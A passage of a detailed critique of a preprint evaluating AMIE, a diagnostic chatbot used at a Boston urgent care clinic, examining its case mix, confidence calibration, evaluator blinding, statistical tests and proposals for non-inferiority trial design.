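| Low back and neck pain | 12 | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Joint pain and injury | 11 | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Other (rare or complex codes) | 8 | 8.2% | 20.5% |
| Vaginal discharge and sexually transmitted infections | 7 | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Abdominal pain and digestive symptoms | 6 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
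| Medication effects and reactions | 4 | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Metabolic and hormonal conditions | 0 | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Back and neck pain was more than twice as common in the study as in the clinic, and skin problems were nearly twice as common. Diagnoses with rare or complex codes were much less common. Metabolic and hormonal conditions, which made up about one in sixteen urgent care visits, did not appear in the study.

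However, the categories in the study's column add up to 89 patients, while the table lists a total of 98. If the nine missing patients all belonged under rare or complex codes, that category would rise to 17% and most of the gap with the clinic would disappear, but the surplus of back pain and skin problems would remain.

It's unclear whether the mix of cases raised or lowered AMIE's accuracy. Most back pain has no identifiable specific cause, so "muscle strain" will often match the chart, and having many such cases should raise the score. But the study also had many rashes, which are harder for a chatbot that cannot see them. Having fewer rare and complex conditions probably helped AMIE. A reader could use accuracy figures for each category to estimate how AMIE would do with the clinic's usual patients, but the preprint gives none. Such figures would be very rough anyway, because the largest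 category had only 14 patients.

### AMIE's confidence during the chat

AMIE was wrong one time in ten, or nearly half the time if only its first answer counts, so it would be easier to use safely if it could signal when it was unsure. The study has some evidence on whether it can, because AMIE kept an internal record during each chat in which it assigned a probability to every diagnosis on its working list. Brodeur and colleagues used these records to follow the list from one turn to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the diagnoses and probabilities and, given the final diagnosis, graded the list at each turn.

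The researchers divided the chats into 55 "successful" ones, in which AMIE's first entry matched the final diagnosis, and 43 "unsuccessful" ones. "Unsuccessful" is a rather harsh label, since the final diagnosis was further down the list in 33 of the 43.

After the first turn, AMIE's working list was already much more accurate in the successful chats than in the unsuccessful ones. It improved in the successful chats as the patient answered more questions, but in the unsuccessful chats it was about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure, the tendency of doctors to settle on a diagnosis too early and stop considering others. But some complaints are easier for any doctor to diagnose, which could also explain the difference. Burning on urination, for example, narrows the possible diagnoses far more than tiredness does. Grouping the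 chats by outcome cannot distinguish between these explanations.

To measure confidence, the researchers looked at the probability AMIE gave its first diagnosis and at the entropy of the whole list, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability AMIE gives to diagnosis i. If AMIE gives asthma 80% and two other conditions 10% each, the entropy is about 0.92. If it gives all three the same probability, the entropy is about 1.58. A lower entropy means AMIE has concentrated the probability on fewer diagnoses.

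AMIE's confidence rose and the entropy of its probabilities fell during the chats, both in those that led to the right diagnosis and in the 43 that did not. Entropy did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a clinic could not use these probabilities to decide which patients need a closer look from a doctor. Brodeur and colleagues note a similar weakness in doctors, citing studies in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

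This finding about confidence is more reliable than the one about turn-by-turn accuracy because it depends less on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family as the one AMIE uses. Gemini graded the accuracy at each turn, and the researchers do not report checking its grades against a physician's. For the confidence finding, physicians decided which chats had succeeded, and Gemini only extracted the probabilities AMIE had given.

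No clinician in the study saw AMIE's written reasoning, which the team withheld mainly because it was too long to read before a visit. Brodeur and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they conclude that showing doctors the written reasoning of such a chatbot is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. Written reasoning also contains more information than a probability. For example, if AMIE had dismissed pneumonia because the patient reported no fever, a doctor who had just measured a temperature of 39°C would know which step to correct.

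## Who rated the answers and how their source was hidden

Eight internists gave the only scores in the Boston study that cover both AMIE and the treating clinicians. All eight appear to have co-authored the study, so it matters whether they could tell which answers were AMIE's. The team edited both sets of answers to hide their source, but when tested, the internists still guessed the source correctly more often than chance would explain.

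### The eight evaluators

Brodeur and colleagues identify the evaluators by initials, which match eight people in the paper's author list. The initials JL fit two authors, but one works for Google Research and the other for Beth Israel Deaconess, which makes the second much more likely. If these matches are right, six of the evaluators worked at Beth Israel Deaconess, one at its parent organisation, Beth Israel Lahey Health, and one at Massachusetts General Hospital. The initials MC match Marc Cohen, one of the five people credited with jointly leading the study.

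None of the eight raters sat on the panel that settled the final diagnoses. The panel's members had also extracted the clinicians' answers from the charts, so they would have recognised those answers.

Three evaluators from a larger group reviewed each patient's case, for a total of 294 reviews, or about 37 per evaluator if they shared the work evenly. The two answers appeared in random order, labeled candidate A and candidate B. Evaluators first scored each answer separately, rating it from 1 to 5 on one question about the diagnoses and four about the plan, and then compared the two side by side.

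The study used the median of the three evaluators' ratings. This limits the influence of one unusually harsh or biased evaluator, but it also hides disagreement, because ratings of 5, 4 and 2 give a plan the same score as three ratings of 4. The preprint doesn't report how often the evaluators agreed. The team completed TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for studies of language models that includes evaluator agreement, but the pages cited for it don't report the agreement.

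Some of the evaluators had also been AI supervisors, though the preprint doesn't report how many. The team made sure nobody evaluated a case they had supervised, because they would have seen AMIE present its diagnoses to that patient. These evaluators had still seen AMIE talk to other patients and may have learned to expect certain patterns in its answers. In the interviews, for example, supervisors mentioned its broad lists of diagnoses in complex cases.

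Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether any evaluator had also treated patients in the study. A doctor would probably recognise their own plan even after heavy editing, so a team repeating the study should also exclude evaluators who treated any of its patients.

### Cutting the lists to the same length

AMIE's list was usually longer than the clinicians', which would often have revealed its source, so for each patient the team cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one.

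Suppose AMIE lists seven possible diagnoses for the patient with the cough: a lingering cough after a cold, asthma, acid reflux, postnasal drip, pneumonia, a side effect of a blood pressure drug, and lung cancer. The clinician's chart lists only asthma and a lingering cough after a cold. The evaluators would see both of the clinician's diagnoses but only the first two of AMIE's.

If the patient has asthma, the shortened list omits nothing important and looks more focused than the one AMIE gave the patient. If the cause is reflux, the evaluators never see the correct diagnosis, which AMIE ranked third. They also never see lung cancer, which AMIE may have included because it would be dangerous to miss.

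Shortening the list of diagnoses can also affect how evaluators judge the plan. For example, AMIE's plan might still recommend a drug to reduce stomach acid after reflux has been cut from the list. If evaluators saw the list and the plan together, as the rating form suggests, they might reasonably consider that drug a waste of money.

The preprint doesn't report how long the lists were after the cuts. But AMIE's accuracy was much lower when only its first one or two entries counted, so the evaluators were often rating lists with a lower chance of including the final diagnosis than the well-known 90%. Some of the clinicians' lists may have been very short, because the editing instructions included deleting entries such as "None" or "Not applicable".

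The cuts were justified because a longer list reveals its source and has an unfair advantage if evaluators mainly look for the correct diagnosis. But a future study could avoid them by asking AMIE and the clinician for the same number of diagnoses, perhaps three. Each could then use the third place for either a likely condition or an unlikely but dangerous one.

### Rewriting both answers in a chatbot's style

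The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both AMIE's and the clinicians' answers in the style of a chatbot, because differences in style could have revealed the source even when the answers were the same length. A doctor might write "PPI x 8 wk, RTC prn", meaning eight weeks of an acid-reducing drug and a return visit if needed, while a chatbot would write the same plan in full sentences.

The preprint includes the two prompts used for this. For the diagnoses, Gemini had to keep the order and content of the list and use one to ten words for each condition. For the management plans, it had to give exactly two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps. Each step had to be a recommendation of 10 to 20 words and could not use the past tense. Every plan therefore had six steps and 60 to 120 words, whatever its original length.

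Gemini was also prompted not to add or remove any content. That instruction can be impossible to follow when the original plan has one treatment or five tests. The table shows how Gemini might rewrite two invented plans for the patient with the cough. The rewritten steps are shortened.

| Part of the plan | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician: diagnostic steps | Chest X-ray done today, normal; breathing test ordered | Get a chest X-ray; get a breathing test |
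| Clinician: treatment steps | Inhaler as needed | Use an inhaler as needed; avoid smoke and other triggers |
| Clinician: follow-up steps | Return in four weeks if no better | Return in four weeks if no better; seek urgent care if breathing becomes difficult |
| AMIE: diagnostic steps | Chest X-ray, breathing test, blood count, allergy test | Get a chest X-ray and a blood count; get a breathing test and an allergy test |
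| AMIE: treatment steps | Inhaler, nasal spray, acid-reducing drug | Try an inhaler; try a nasal spray and an acid-reducing drug |
| AMIE: follow-up steps | See the doctor this week; see a lung specialist if the cough persists; seek emergency care if breathless | See a lung specialist if the cough persists; seek emergency care if breathless |

In this example, the clinician gave one treatment and one follow-up step, but the rewritten plan must have two of each, so it gains two pieces of sensible advice that the clinician never wrote down. That would probably improve its rating. But the ban on the past tense makes an X-ray the patient has already had look like one they still need. An evaluator could mark the plan down for ordering it, or fail to realise that a normal result had already made pneumonia unlikely.

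AMIE's plan keeps all four tests, but only by combining them. With longer explanations, some tests would not fit within 20 words, and Gemini might leave them out, making AMIE's plan look more economical than it was. The evaluators still rated the clinicians' plans higher on cost effectiveness, so the difference between the original plans may have been larger than the published difference.

In the example, Gemini also removed AMIE's advice to see the doctor this week. Gemini was instructed to assume that the patient already had an in-person visit scheduled within the next week and not to mention it. This removes an obvious clue to the source, because AMIE wrote its plans before the appointment. But the clinicians wrote theirs at or after the appointment, and the published prompt makes no exception for them. If a clinician wanted to see the patient again in a week, Gemini could have wrongly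 removed that follow-up visit from the plan.

The rewriting also means the ratings measure a plan's medical content, not how well it was written. This is reasonable for a comparison of clinical judgement, and it prevents AMIE from gaining an advantage through neat formatting. But patients need to understand their plans, and the ratings don't show whether AMIE or the clinicians wrote more clearly.

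### Checking that the rewriting kept the meaning

The study team compared a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals and looked for clinically significant differences. The preprint reports results for 30 AMIE outputs and 30 clinician outputs:

| Clinically significant difference | AMIE outputs (of 30) | Clinician outputs (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Added information | 1 | 0 |
| Changed information | 2 | 0 |
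| Removed information | 0 | 0 |

One output can have more than one kind of difference, so these figures mean the rewriting altered two or three of the 30 AMIE outputs. At the same rate, it would have altered roughly seven to ten of AMIE's 98 answers. The preprint doesn't describe the differences or say whether the team corrected them before the evaluators saw the answers.

All three altered outputs were AMIE's, which is surprising because AMIE already wrote like a chatbot and its answers presumably needed less editing. But the numbers are too small to show that Gemini treated the two sides differently. If three of the 60 outputs were altered at random, all three would come from the same side about 24% of the time. Finding no problems in 30 clinician outputs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in ten.

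The audit's finding that no information was removed is harder to explain, because the team routinely cut AMIE's lists. The audit may have covered only Gemini's rewriting, not the cuts, or the auditors may not have considered the missing diagnoses clinically significant. The first explanation seems more likely, and if it is correct, nobody has measured how much useful content the cuts removed.

The methods section describes the audit as a manual check of 270 outputs that "ensured semantic integrity", but the results cover only 60. The preprint doesn't explain the difference. The team could have checked 270 of the study's 392 texts (a list and a plan from each side for 98 patients) and reported only some of the results. Or 270 might be the number of individual judgements, if several people checked each output for several kinds of difference. In that case, the 60 outputs can't all have received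 the same number of judgements, because 270 is not a multiple of 60. Until the team explains the discrepancy, the 60 outputs with published results are the safer basis for judging the rewriting.

### Whether the evaluators could tell which answer was AMIE's

The last question on the rating form was which answer came from AMIE and which from the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues report that evaluators guessed in 84% of cases and guessed correctly in "only 59%" of all cases. They present this as evidence that the blinding worked.

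The 59% of cases in which the evaluators identified the source correctly is a share of all cases, including those in which they did not guess. If they guessed at random in 84% of cases, they would be right in about 42% of all cases, so the 59% should be compared with 42% rather than 50%.

The preprint gives the more precise figure of 59.18% for a sample of 98, which corresponds to 58 patients' cases. Its discussion gives the 84% as a share of cases too. If both figures refer to the same 98 cases, the 84% corresponds to 82 cases, the only whole number that rounds to that percentage.

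| Result | Cases | Share of all 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed correctly | 58 | 59% |
| Guessed incorrectly | 24 | 24% |
| Made no guess | 16 | 16% |

The evaluators were therefore right in 58 of the 82 cases in which they guessed, or 71% (95% confidence interval about 61% to 81%). Coin flips would produce a result this far from 50% less than once in a thousand tries, so chance alone does not explain their accuracy.

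If the evaluators recognised AMIE's answer in 34 cases and guessed at random in another 48, they would on average be right in all of the 34 and half of the 48, or 58 in total. On this simple model, the blinding failed for about a third of the patients and worked for the rest. In reality, the evaluators probably had a suspicion in many cases but weren't sure.

The 71% figure may overstate how well each evaluator could recognise AMIE. Three evaluators reviewed each case, but the preprint gives one result per case and doesn't explain how the team combined the guesses. If the team used the majority guess, it would be right more often than a typical evaluator. For example, if three evaluators guessed independently and each was right 64% of the time, which is still better than chance, the majority would be right about 71% of the time.

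Raters could probably tell the source of some answers from their content, which Gemini had instructions to preserve when rewriting them. A plan based on something the clinician heard through a stethoscope would still reflect that finding, and AMIE might recommend a physical examination that the clinician had already done. Removing these clues would have meant changing the medical advice.

A correct guess also doesn't prove that the evaluator was biased. Evaluators guessed after rating both answers, so their ratings could have influenced their guesses. An evaluator might fairly rate plan A as more practical, then correctly guess that a working doctor wrote it. The clinicians' plans scored significantly higher for practicality, which may explain some of the correct guesses.

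Splitting the ratings by whether the evaluators had guessed correctly would not help much either. If AMIE scored well when they mistook its answer for the clinician's, they may have favoured doctors, or they may have assumed a doctor wrote the answer because it was good. Asking evaluators to explain each guess would be more informative, because their reasons could show whether they relied on a clue in the text ("it assumes a normal chest examination") or on a judgement of quality ("it was the better plan").

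If knowing the source did influence the ratings, it is unclear which side benefited. Raters who co-authored the study might have wanted AMIE to do well, which could have hidden a lead for the clinicians. But doctors might also trust a plan more if they think a colleague wrote it, which could have exaggerated the clinicians' lead in practicality and cost effectiveness.

### The evaluators also rated AMIE's conversations

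The same eight physicians also rated the quality of AMIE's chats with patients. An evaluator who had read the possible diagnoses AMIE gave near the end of a chat could identify its answer by checking whether candidate A or candidate B contained the same conditions, and rewriting the answers would not prevent this.

Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether the team removed AMIE's diagnoses from the transcripts before the evaluators read them, but the rating form suggests that it did not. On the form, evaluators rated how accurately, clearly and comprehensively AMIE had explained clinical information, and AMIE received the top mark for accuracy in 93 of the 98 chats. Much of that explanation presumably came when AMIE presented its assessment, so evaluators would have had little to rate if the assessment had been removed.

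The order of the tasks could also have protected the blinding, since the chat could not have revealed the source to evaluators who had already rated the diagnoses and plans. The preprint lists the questions about the conversation as the first two parts of the form and those about the diagnoses and plans as the third, but it doesn't say in what order the evaluators completed them or whether the same three evaluators did both tasks for a given patient.

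Evaluators probably did not routinely match the answers to the chats. In the guessing test, they guessed wrong or did not guess in 40 of the 98 cases, but someone who had just read that AMIE suspected reflux would usually recognise a list with reflux at the top. They may have forgotten the details of the chat by then, or the two lists may have been too similar to tell apart, which is plausible because many clinicians had read AMIE's list before writing their own notes.

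A future study can easily avoid this problem by having different physicians rate the conversations. If it has too few physicians for that, the same ones could rate the diagnoses and plans before the conversations. Evaluators need some information about the patient to judge whether a plan is appropriate, but a short case summary without suggested diagnoses would be enough.

### Using the method in later trials

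Brodeur and colleagues argue that the blinding reduced bias and "can serve as a model for future clinical trials". Much of the procedure is worth copying. The team dealt with the two most obvious clues, length and style, and presented the answers in random order. It also published its prompts and checked some of the rewritten answers. Readers can judge how well the blinding worked only because the team also asked the evaluators to guess the source.

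The fixed number of steps and the choice of evaluators most need to change. A template that allows one to four steps in each part would force fewer additions and omissions. It would reveal something about the source, because AMIE might use more steps than the clinicians, but evaluators should be able to see a long list of tests when they judge cost.

A study could also show each evaluator only one of the two answers for each patient. This would prevent evaluators from looking for clues by comparing the answers, but the study would need more reviews and would lose the side-by-side ratings. Such clues were less of a problem in the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, because a cardiologist completed every assessment, with or without AMIE's help.

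The most useful addition would be evaluators who are physicians with no role in the study. They would have less reason to hope for a particular result, and they would not have watched AMIE at work. They would also know less about how this clinic's doctors usually treat a cough or a sore back, which would make AMIE's answers harder to recognise. Even if they recognised some of them, their ratings would be easier to trust.

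Outside physicians would be at a disadvantage on one question, however. Evaluators had to rate how easily patients and staff could carry out a plan "given the context of our health system", and a doctor from another city may not know how long patients in Boston wait for a breathing test. A study could therefore use both local and outside physicians and report their ratings separately. If the two groups agreed about the quality of the diagnoses and the safety of the plans, the evaluators' connection to the study would matter much less.

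Three outside physicians could check for bias in a few days, without new patients, by rating the existing edited answers for a random 30 of the Boston study's 98 cases. Thirty cases would be too few to detect a modest bias, but they could reveal a large one before other teams adopt the method. Google Research has already announced a nationwide randomised study of its conversational AI with Included Health, a US provider of virtual care.

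## How the differential diagnoses were rated

The evaluators rated the clinicians' differential diagnoses slightly higher than AMIE's. Chance could explain the gap, so Brodeur and colleagues report no significant difference. But 98 patients were too few to show that the two were equally good, because the ratings are also consistent with a moderate lead for the clinicians or a small one for AMIE.

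### The questions on the form

Evaluators first scored each list by itself. The form asked: "To what extent did Candidate A/B construct a sensible DIFFERENTIAL DIAGNOSIS?" It described only the two ends of the five-point scale:

- **1:** "Poor differential diagnosis AND fails to consider the correct diagnosis"
- **5:** "Constructs a sensible differential diagnosis, including the correct diagnosis"

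This wording combines good sense and correctness, which don't always go together. Suppose the patient with the cough turns out to have whooping cough, and the list contains asthma, acid reflux and postnasal drip. The list is sensible but lacks the correct diagnosis, so it deserves neither a 5 nor a 1. The form allows one evaluator to give it a 4 for good reasoning and another to give it a 2 for missing the diagnosis.

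Evaluators then compared the quality of the two lists side by side, rating either one much better or slightly better, or the two equal. The question's wording doesn't refer to the correct diagnosis.

### Whether the evaluators knew the final diagnosis

Evaluators need to know the correct diagnosis to apply the five-point scale as worded. Brodeur and colleagues don't say whether they knew it. In the study's timeline, the ratings are in the same step as the chart review, eight weeks after the visit, so the team could have given the evaluators the final diagnoses.

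If the raters knew the final diagnoses, the clinicians had an advantage for the 35 patients whose final diagnosis was the clinician's own presumptive one. Knowing the outcome also tends to make people judge reasonable guesses more harshly when they turned out to be wrong.

If the evaluators did not know the correct diagnosis, they had to decide for themselves what the patient probably had. They might well have assumed that a condition on both lists was correct. Their scores would then measure how plausible a list looks to another internist, and a plausible list that missed the diagnosis could still get a 5.

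The published totals are consistent with the evaluators either checking or not checking AMIE's shortened lists against the final diagnosis. The lists received 59 ratings of 5. AMIE's first entry matched the final diagnosis for 55 patients, and one of its first two did for 68, so about 59 ratings of 5 would be unsurprising even if the evaluators had checked every list. The team could find out more by counting the shortened lists that got a 5 without containing the final diagnosis. If there were many, the evaluators either didn't know the final diagnosis or didn't require the lists to include it.

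### The ratings for the 98 patients

In the side-by-side comparison, the evaluators judged the lists equal for about two thirds of the patients.

| Median judgement | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's list much better | 9 | 9% |
| Clinician's list slightly better | 9 | 9% |
| Equal quality | 67 | 68% |
| AMIE's list slightly better | 11 | 11% |
| AMIE's list much better | 2 | 2% |

The clinicians' list was rated better for 18 patients and AMIE's for 13. If the lists were equally good overall, a split at least this uneven would happen about 47% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

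The strong preferences are more lopsided, at nine to two in the clinicians' favour. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, and singling out the most uneven row in a table makes a chance result more likely. The preprint doesn't describe the nine cases in which AMIE's list was rated much worse. AMIE may have missed something obvious, or the shortening of its lists may have removed its best entry. A description of these cases would probably be more useful to a clinic than another statistical test.

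The separate scores also favour the clinicians a little:

| Score | AMIE's lists | Clinicians' lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 4 | 22 | 24 |
| 5 | 59 | 66 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Scores of 4 or 5 | 81 (83%) | 90 (92%) |

The mean scores differ by only 0.16 points, but 17 of AMIE's lists scored below 4, compared with 8 of the clinicians'. Most of the difference in these counts comes from scores of 3.

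All these figures use the median of three evaluators' ratings, which makes ties more common. Suppose each evaluator independently prefers AMIE's list 20% of the time, prefers the clinician's 20% of the time and otherwise rates them equal. Each evaluator would report a tie for 60% of patients, but the median would be a tie for 79%, because it shows a preference only when at least two of the three evaluators share it. Real evaluators don't judge independently, so the effect in Boston was probably smaller.

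### How the significance test works

Brodeur and colleagues compared the separate scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It suits this study because it compares the two lists for the same patient, so a difficult case counts against both sides. Here is how it works for six invented patients:

| Patient | AMIE | Clinician | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | Left out |
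| B | 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | +1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 5 | −3 | 5 |

The analyst subtracts one score from the other for each patient, drops patients whose two scores are equal, and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring the sign. Patients B, C and E tie for the smallest difference, so each gets rank 2, the average of ranks 1, 2 and 3. The ranks in AMIE's favour add up to 2 and those in the clinician's favour to 13.

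If neither side had a real advantage, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Five differences can have 32 combinations of signs, and 8 of them give a split at least as uneven as 2 to 13, so the p-value is 8/32, or 0.25. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

The study ran this test on all five scored questions, which made it more likely that at least one result would be "significant" by chance. If the two sides were equal on every question and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). To correct for this, the Bonferroni method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. An uncorrected p-value of 0.03, for example, becomes 0.15 and no longer counts as significant.

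### What the published p-value of 0.6 means

The preprint reports a p-value of 0.6 for the differential diagnoses. Its methods section states that the team applied the Bonferroni correction, but not whether the printed p-values are corrected.

The p-values are almost certainly the corrected ones. An exact check would need each patient's pair of scores, which the team has not published, but the totals allow a rough check. The last column of this table uses them to estimate the uncorrected p-value, assuming that AMIE's and the clinician's scores for the same patient are unrelated.

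| Question | Published p | Published p divided by 5 | Rough uncorrected p from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Plan: appropriateness | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Plan: safety | 1.0 | 0.2 or more | 0.5 |
| Plan: practicality | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Plan: cost effectiveness | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

The estimates are close to the published p-values divided by five and far from the published values themselves, which suggests that the published values already include a correction that multiplies them by five. The p-value of 1.0 for safety also suggests this, because the correction turns any value of 0.2 or more into 1, while an uncorrected p-value of exactly 1 would require a perfect balance between the two sides.

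So the uncorrected p-value for the diagnoses is about 0.12. If AMIE and the clinicians were equally good, about one study in eight would find a gap at least as large as the observed one. A p-value of 0.12 isn't significant by the usual standard either, but a reader who takes the 0.6 at face value will think the scores were much more evenly balanced than they were.

The correction for multiple questions reduces the chance of reporting a difference that isn't there. That makes it appropriate for the claim that the clinicians' plans were more practical, which remained statistically significant after correction, but not for a claim of similarity, because each additional question makes it harder to find a difference on any of them. If the form had contained twenty questions instead of five, the same ratings of the diagnoses would have had a corrected p-value of 1.0, and AMIE would have looked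 even more similar to the clinicians.

### What the paired scores could add

Another way to analyse such ratings is to sort them into favourable and unfavourable. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which compared AMIE with primary care physicians in simulated visits. They counted the top two scores on five-point scales as favourable, then applied McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one side's answer was rated favourably and the other's was not.

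In Boston, the clinicians had nine more favourable lists than AMIE. How convincing that is depends on how the unfavourable scores were paired:

- If all 8 patients with an unfavourable list from the clinician also had one from AMIE, the two sides differed for only 9 patients, and the clinician did better every time. The p-value would be 0.004.
- If no patient had an unfavourable list from both sides, they differed for 25 patients, and the clinician did better for 17 of them. The p-value would be 0.11.

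The truth is probably somewhere in between, since some cases are hard for everyone. These p-values are uncorrected, and choosing a new test after seeing the results can easily mislead, so they don't overturn the published finding. They do show how much depends on the data for individual cases, which would fit in a 98-row spreadsheet. A team repeating the study should publish that spreadsheet, with the three ratings behind each median.

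### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A significance test checks whether the data would be unlikely if the two sides were equal. A small study often provides too little evidence to reject equality, even when the two sides differ. With only three patients, for example, this test could not find a significant difference between a chatbot and a doctor, however large the difference was.

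A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. If the evaluators prefer the clinician's list for b patients and AMIE's for c patients out of n, the gap and its 95% interval are:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 18, c = 13 and n = 98, the gap is 5 percentage points in the clinicians' favour, give or take 11. The interval runs from 6 points in AMIE's favour, a small advantage, to 16 points in the clinicians' favour. A 16-point gap would mean that, out of every 100 patients, the clinician had the better list for 16 more patients than AMIE did, and few clinics would call that equal.

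Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 98 patients as independent. Eleven attendings handled most of the visits, and the same eight evaluators scored everything, so one unusually good or careless doctor could affect several results at once.

The study also had little chance of detecting a modest gap. If the true gap were the 5 points observed, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time. The true gap would have to be about 16 points for that chance to reach 80%. The team chose the sample size for feasibility.

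The scale makes small differences even harder to see. The question comes from PACES, a rubric for assessing doctors in training, and experienced doctors should score near the top of it. One side got 59 fives out of 98 and the other got 66, so both got a 5 for at least 27 patients and possibly for as many as 59. The Wilcoxon test drops those pairs. If both lists got a 5 but one was excellent and the other only good, only the side-by-side question could detect the difference.

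Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the ratings "suggested similar" quality, but in the discussion they write that they "demonstrated" it, which is too strong a word for these data.

### Setting up a test for non-inferiority

A team that wants to show that AMIE's diagnoses are about as good as a clinician's needs a different design. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be before the loss matters. This limit is the margin. They start from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to contradict that. A small or sloppy sample then usually leads to no conclusion instead of a flattering one. (An equivalence trial also sets a limit in the other direction.)

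For the side-by-side ratings, the steps would be:

1. Choose the measure, here the gap between how often evaluators prefer the clinician's list and how often they prefer AMIE's.
2. Choose the margin, for example 10 percentage points, and register it before the first patient enrols.
3. Collect the ratings and calculate the 95% interval for the gap.
4. Call AMIE non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below a 10-point lead for the clinicians.

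The Boston study did not set a non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 10 points, its result would have been inconclusive, because the interval reaches 16 points. With a margin of 20 points, AMIE would have counted as non-inferior, but it would not be fair to choose that margin after seeing the result.

Choosing the margin is a medical judgement, and 10 points is only an illustration. One basis for it could be a comparison in which evaluators rate lists from attendings and residents at the same clinic. If they preferred the attendings' lists by 8 points, a margin of 10 would allow AMIE to trail the attendings by more than the residents do, which seems too generous for a system meant to match a fully trained doctor.

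The margin largely determines how many patients the study needs. For an 80% chance of success, the approximate number is:

n = 7.85 × s / (M − g)²

Here s is the share of patients for whom the evaluators prefer one list, M is the margin and g is the clinicians' true lead. The 7.85 comes from the 95% interval and the 80% chance of success. In Boston s was 31/98, or 0.32, which gives these numbers:

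| Margin | Patients needed if the two sides are equally good | Patients needed if clinicians truly lead by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 | 110 |
| 15 points | 110 | 250 |
| 10 points | 250 | 990 |
| 5 points | 990 | No sample is large enough |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The Boston clinic took about eight months to produce 98 analysable cases. At that rate, 250 cases would take around 20 months and 990 would take almost seven years. A study with a strict margin would need many clinics, or a much easier way of enrolling patients than a supervised video call.

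Liévin and colleagues already use the term "non-inferior" for AMIE's management reasoning in simulated visits. On some measures, AMIE did significantly better than the physicians. Specialists rated its overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, against 72% for the physicians, and a lead that clear satisfies any non-inferiority margin. On other measures the results were close. At the third visit, AMIE avoided inappropriate investigations in 88% of cases and the physicians in 90% (p = 0.841). That p-value comes from a test for a difference, so it can't establish non-inferiority. Showing non-inferiority for a result like this requires checking the confidence interval against the margin.

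A weakness of non-inferiority trials is that anything that makes the two sides look more alike helps the new method pass. Clinicians who read AMIE's list before writing their notes, as many did in Boston, could do this, as could evaluators who rate nearly everything equal. In the formula, a smaller s even reduces the number of patients required.

To guard against this, a team could mix deliberately weakened lists among the real ones, for example by replacing the correct diagnosis with a less likely condition in 20 of the clinicians' lists. Evaluators should prefer the intact versions by a wide margin. If they don't, the ratings can't be used to identify a bad list, and a finding that AMIE is no worse than the clinicians would mean very little.

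## How the management plans were rated

The evaluators compared the two management plans for each patient and preferred the clinician's for 26 patients and AMIE's for 25. But the clinicians' plans had higher average scores on all four qualities that the evaluators scored separately, and the differences in cost effectiveness and practicality were statistically significant. The few plans with very poor scores were all AMIE's.

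### The four qualities

The evaluators gave each plan four scores from 1 to 5. As with the diagnoses, the form described only the two ends of each scale:

| Quality | Meaning of a 1 | Meaning of a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Wrong for this visit and unlikely to address the patient's concerns | Entirely right for this visit and likely to address them |
| Cost effectiveness | Uses too many resources at this point in the patient's care | Balances the patient's concerns with cost |
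| Practicality | Very impractical and hard to carry out in "our health system" | Very practical and easy to carry out there |
| Safety | Likely to cause avoidable harm if carried out | No chance of causing avoidable harm if carried out |

The form included no prices, so the evaluators scored cost effectiveness by whether a plan did more than the situation called for. This is looser than the meaning in health economics, which is the amount of health that a given sum of money buys. The low end of the scale covers only overuse, so a plan that did too little would presumably lose marks for appropriateness instead.

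Of the 196 plans, 173 got a 5 for safety, although hardly any real plan meets the literal standard for that score, since even a week of ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding. The evaluators probably took a 5 to mean that they saw no particular danger. That reading is sensible, but under it a very safe plan gets the same score as a plan whose danger nobody noticed.

### The scores

The preprint gives these counts, each based on the median of three evaluators. No plan from either side scored 1 on any quality.

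| Quality | Author of the plan | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Published p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | AMIE | 4 | 13 | 17 | 64 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| | Clinician | 0 | 6 | 18 | 74 | 4.7 | |
| Cost effectiveness | AMIE | 4 | 11 | 17 | 66 | 4.5 | 0.004 |
| | Clinician | 0 | 3 | 9 | 86 | 4.8 | |
| Practicality | AMIE | 2 | 4 | 19 | 73 | 4.7 | 0.003 |
| | Clinician | 0 | 0 | 7 | 91 | 4.9 | |
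| Safety | AMIE | 2 | 5 | 5 | 86 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| | Clinician | 0 | 5 | 6 | 87 | 4.8 | |

AMIE's plans scored well. Even on cost effectiveness, where the clinicians' lead was largest, about two thirds of them got full marks. The clinicians' plans got 86 full marks out of 98 for cost effectiveness and 91 for practicality.

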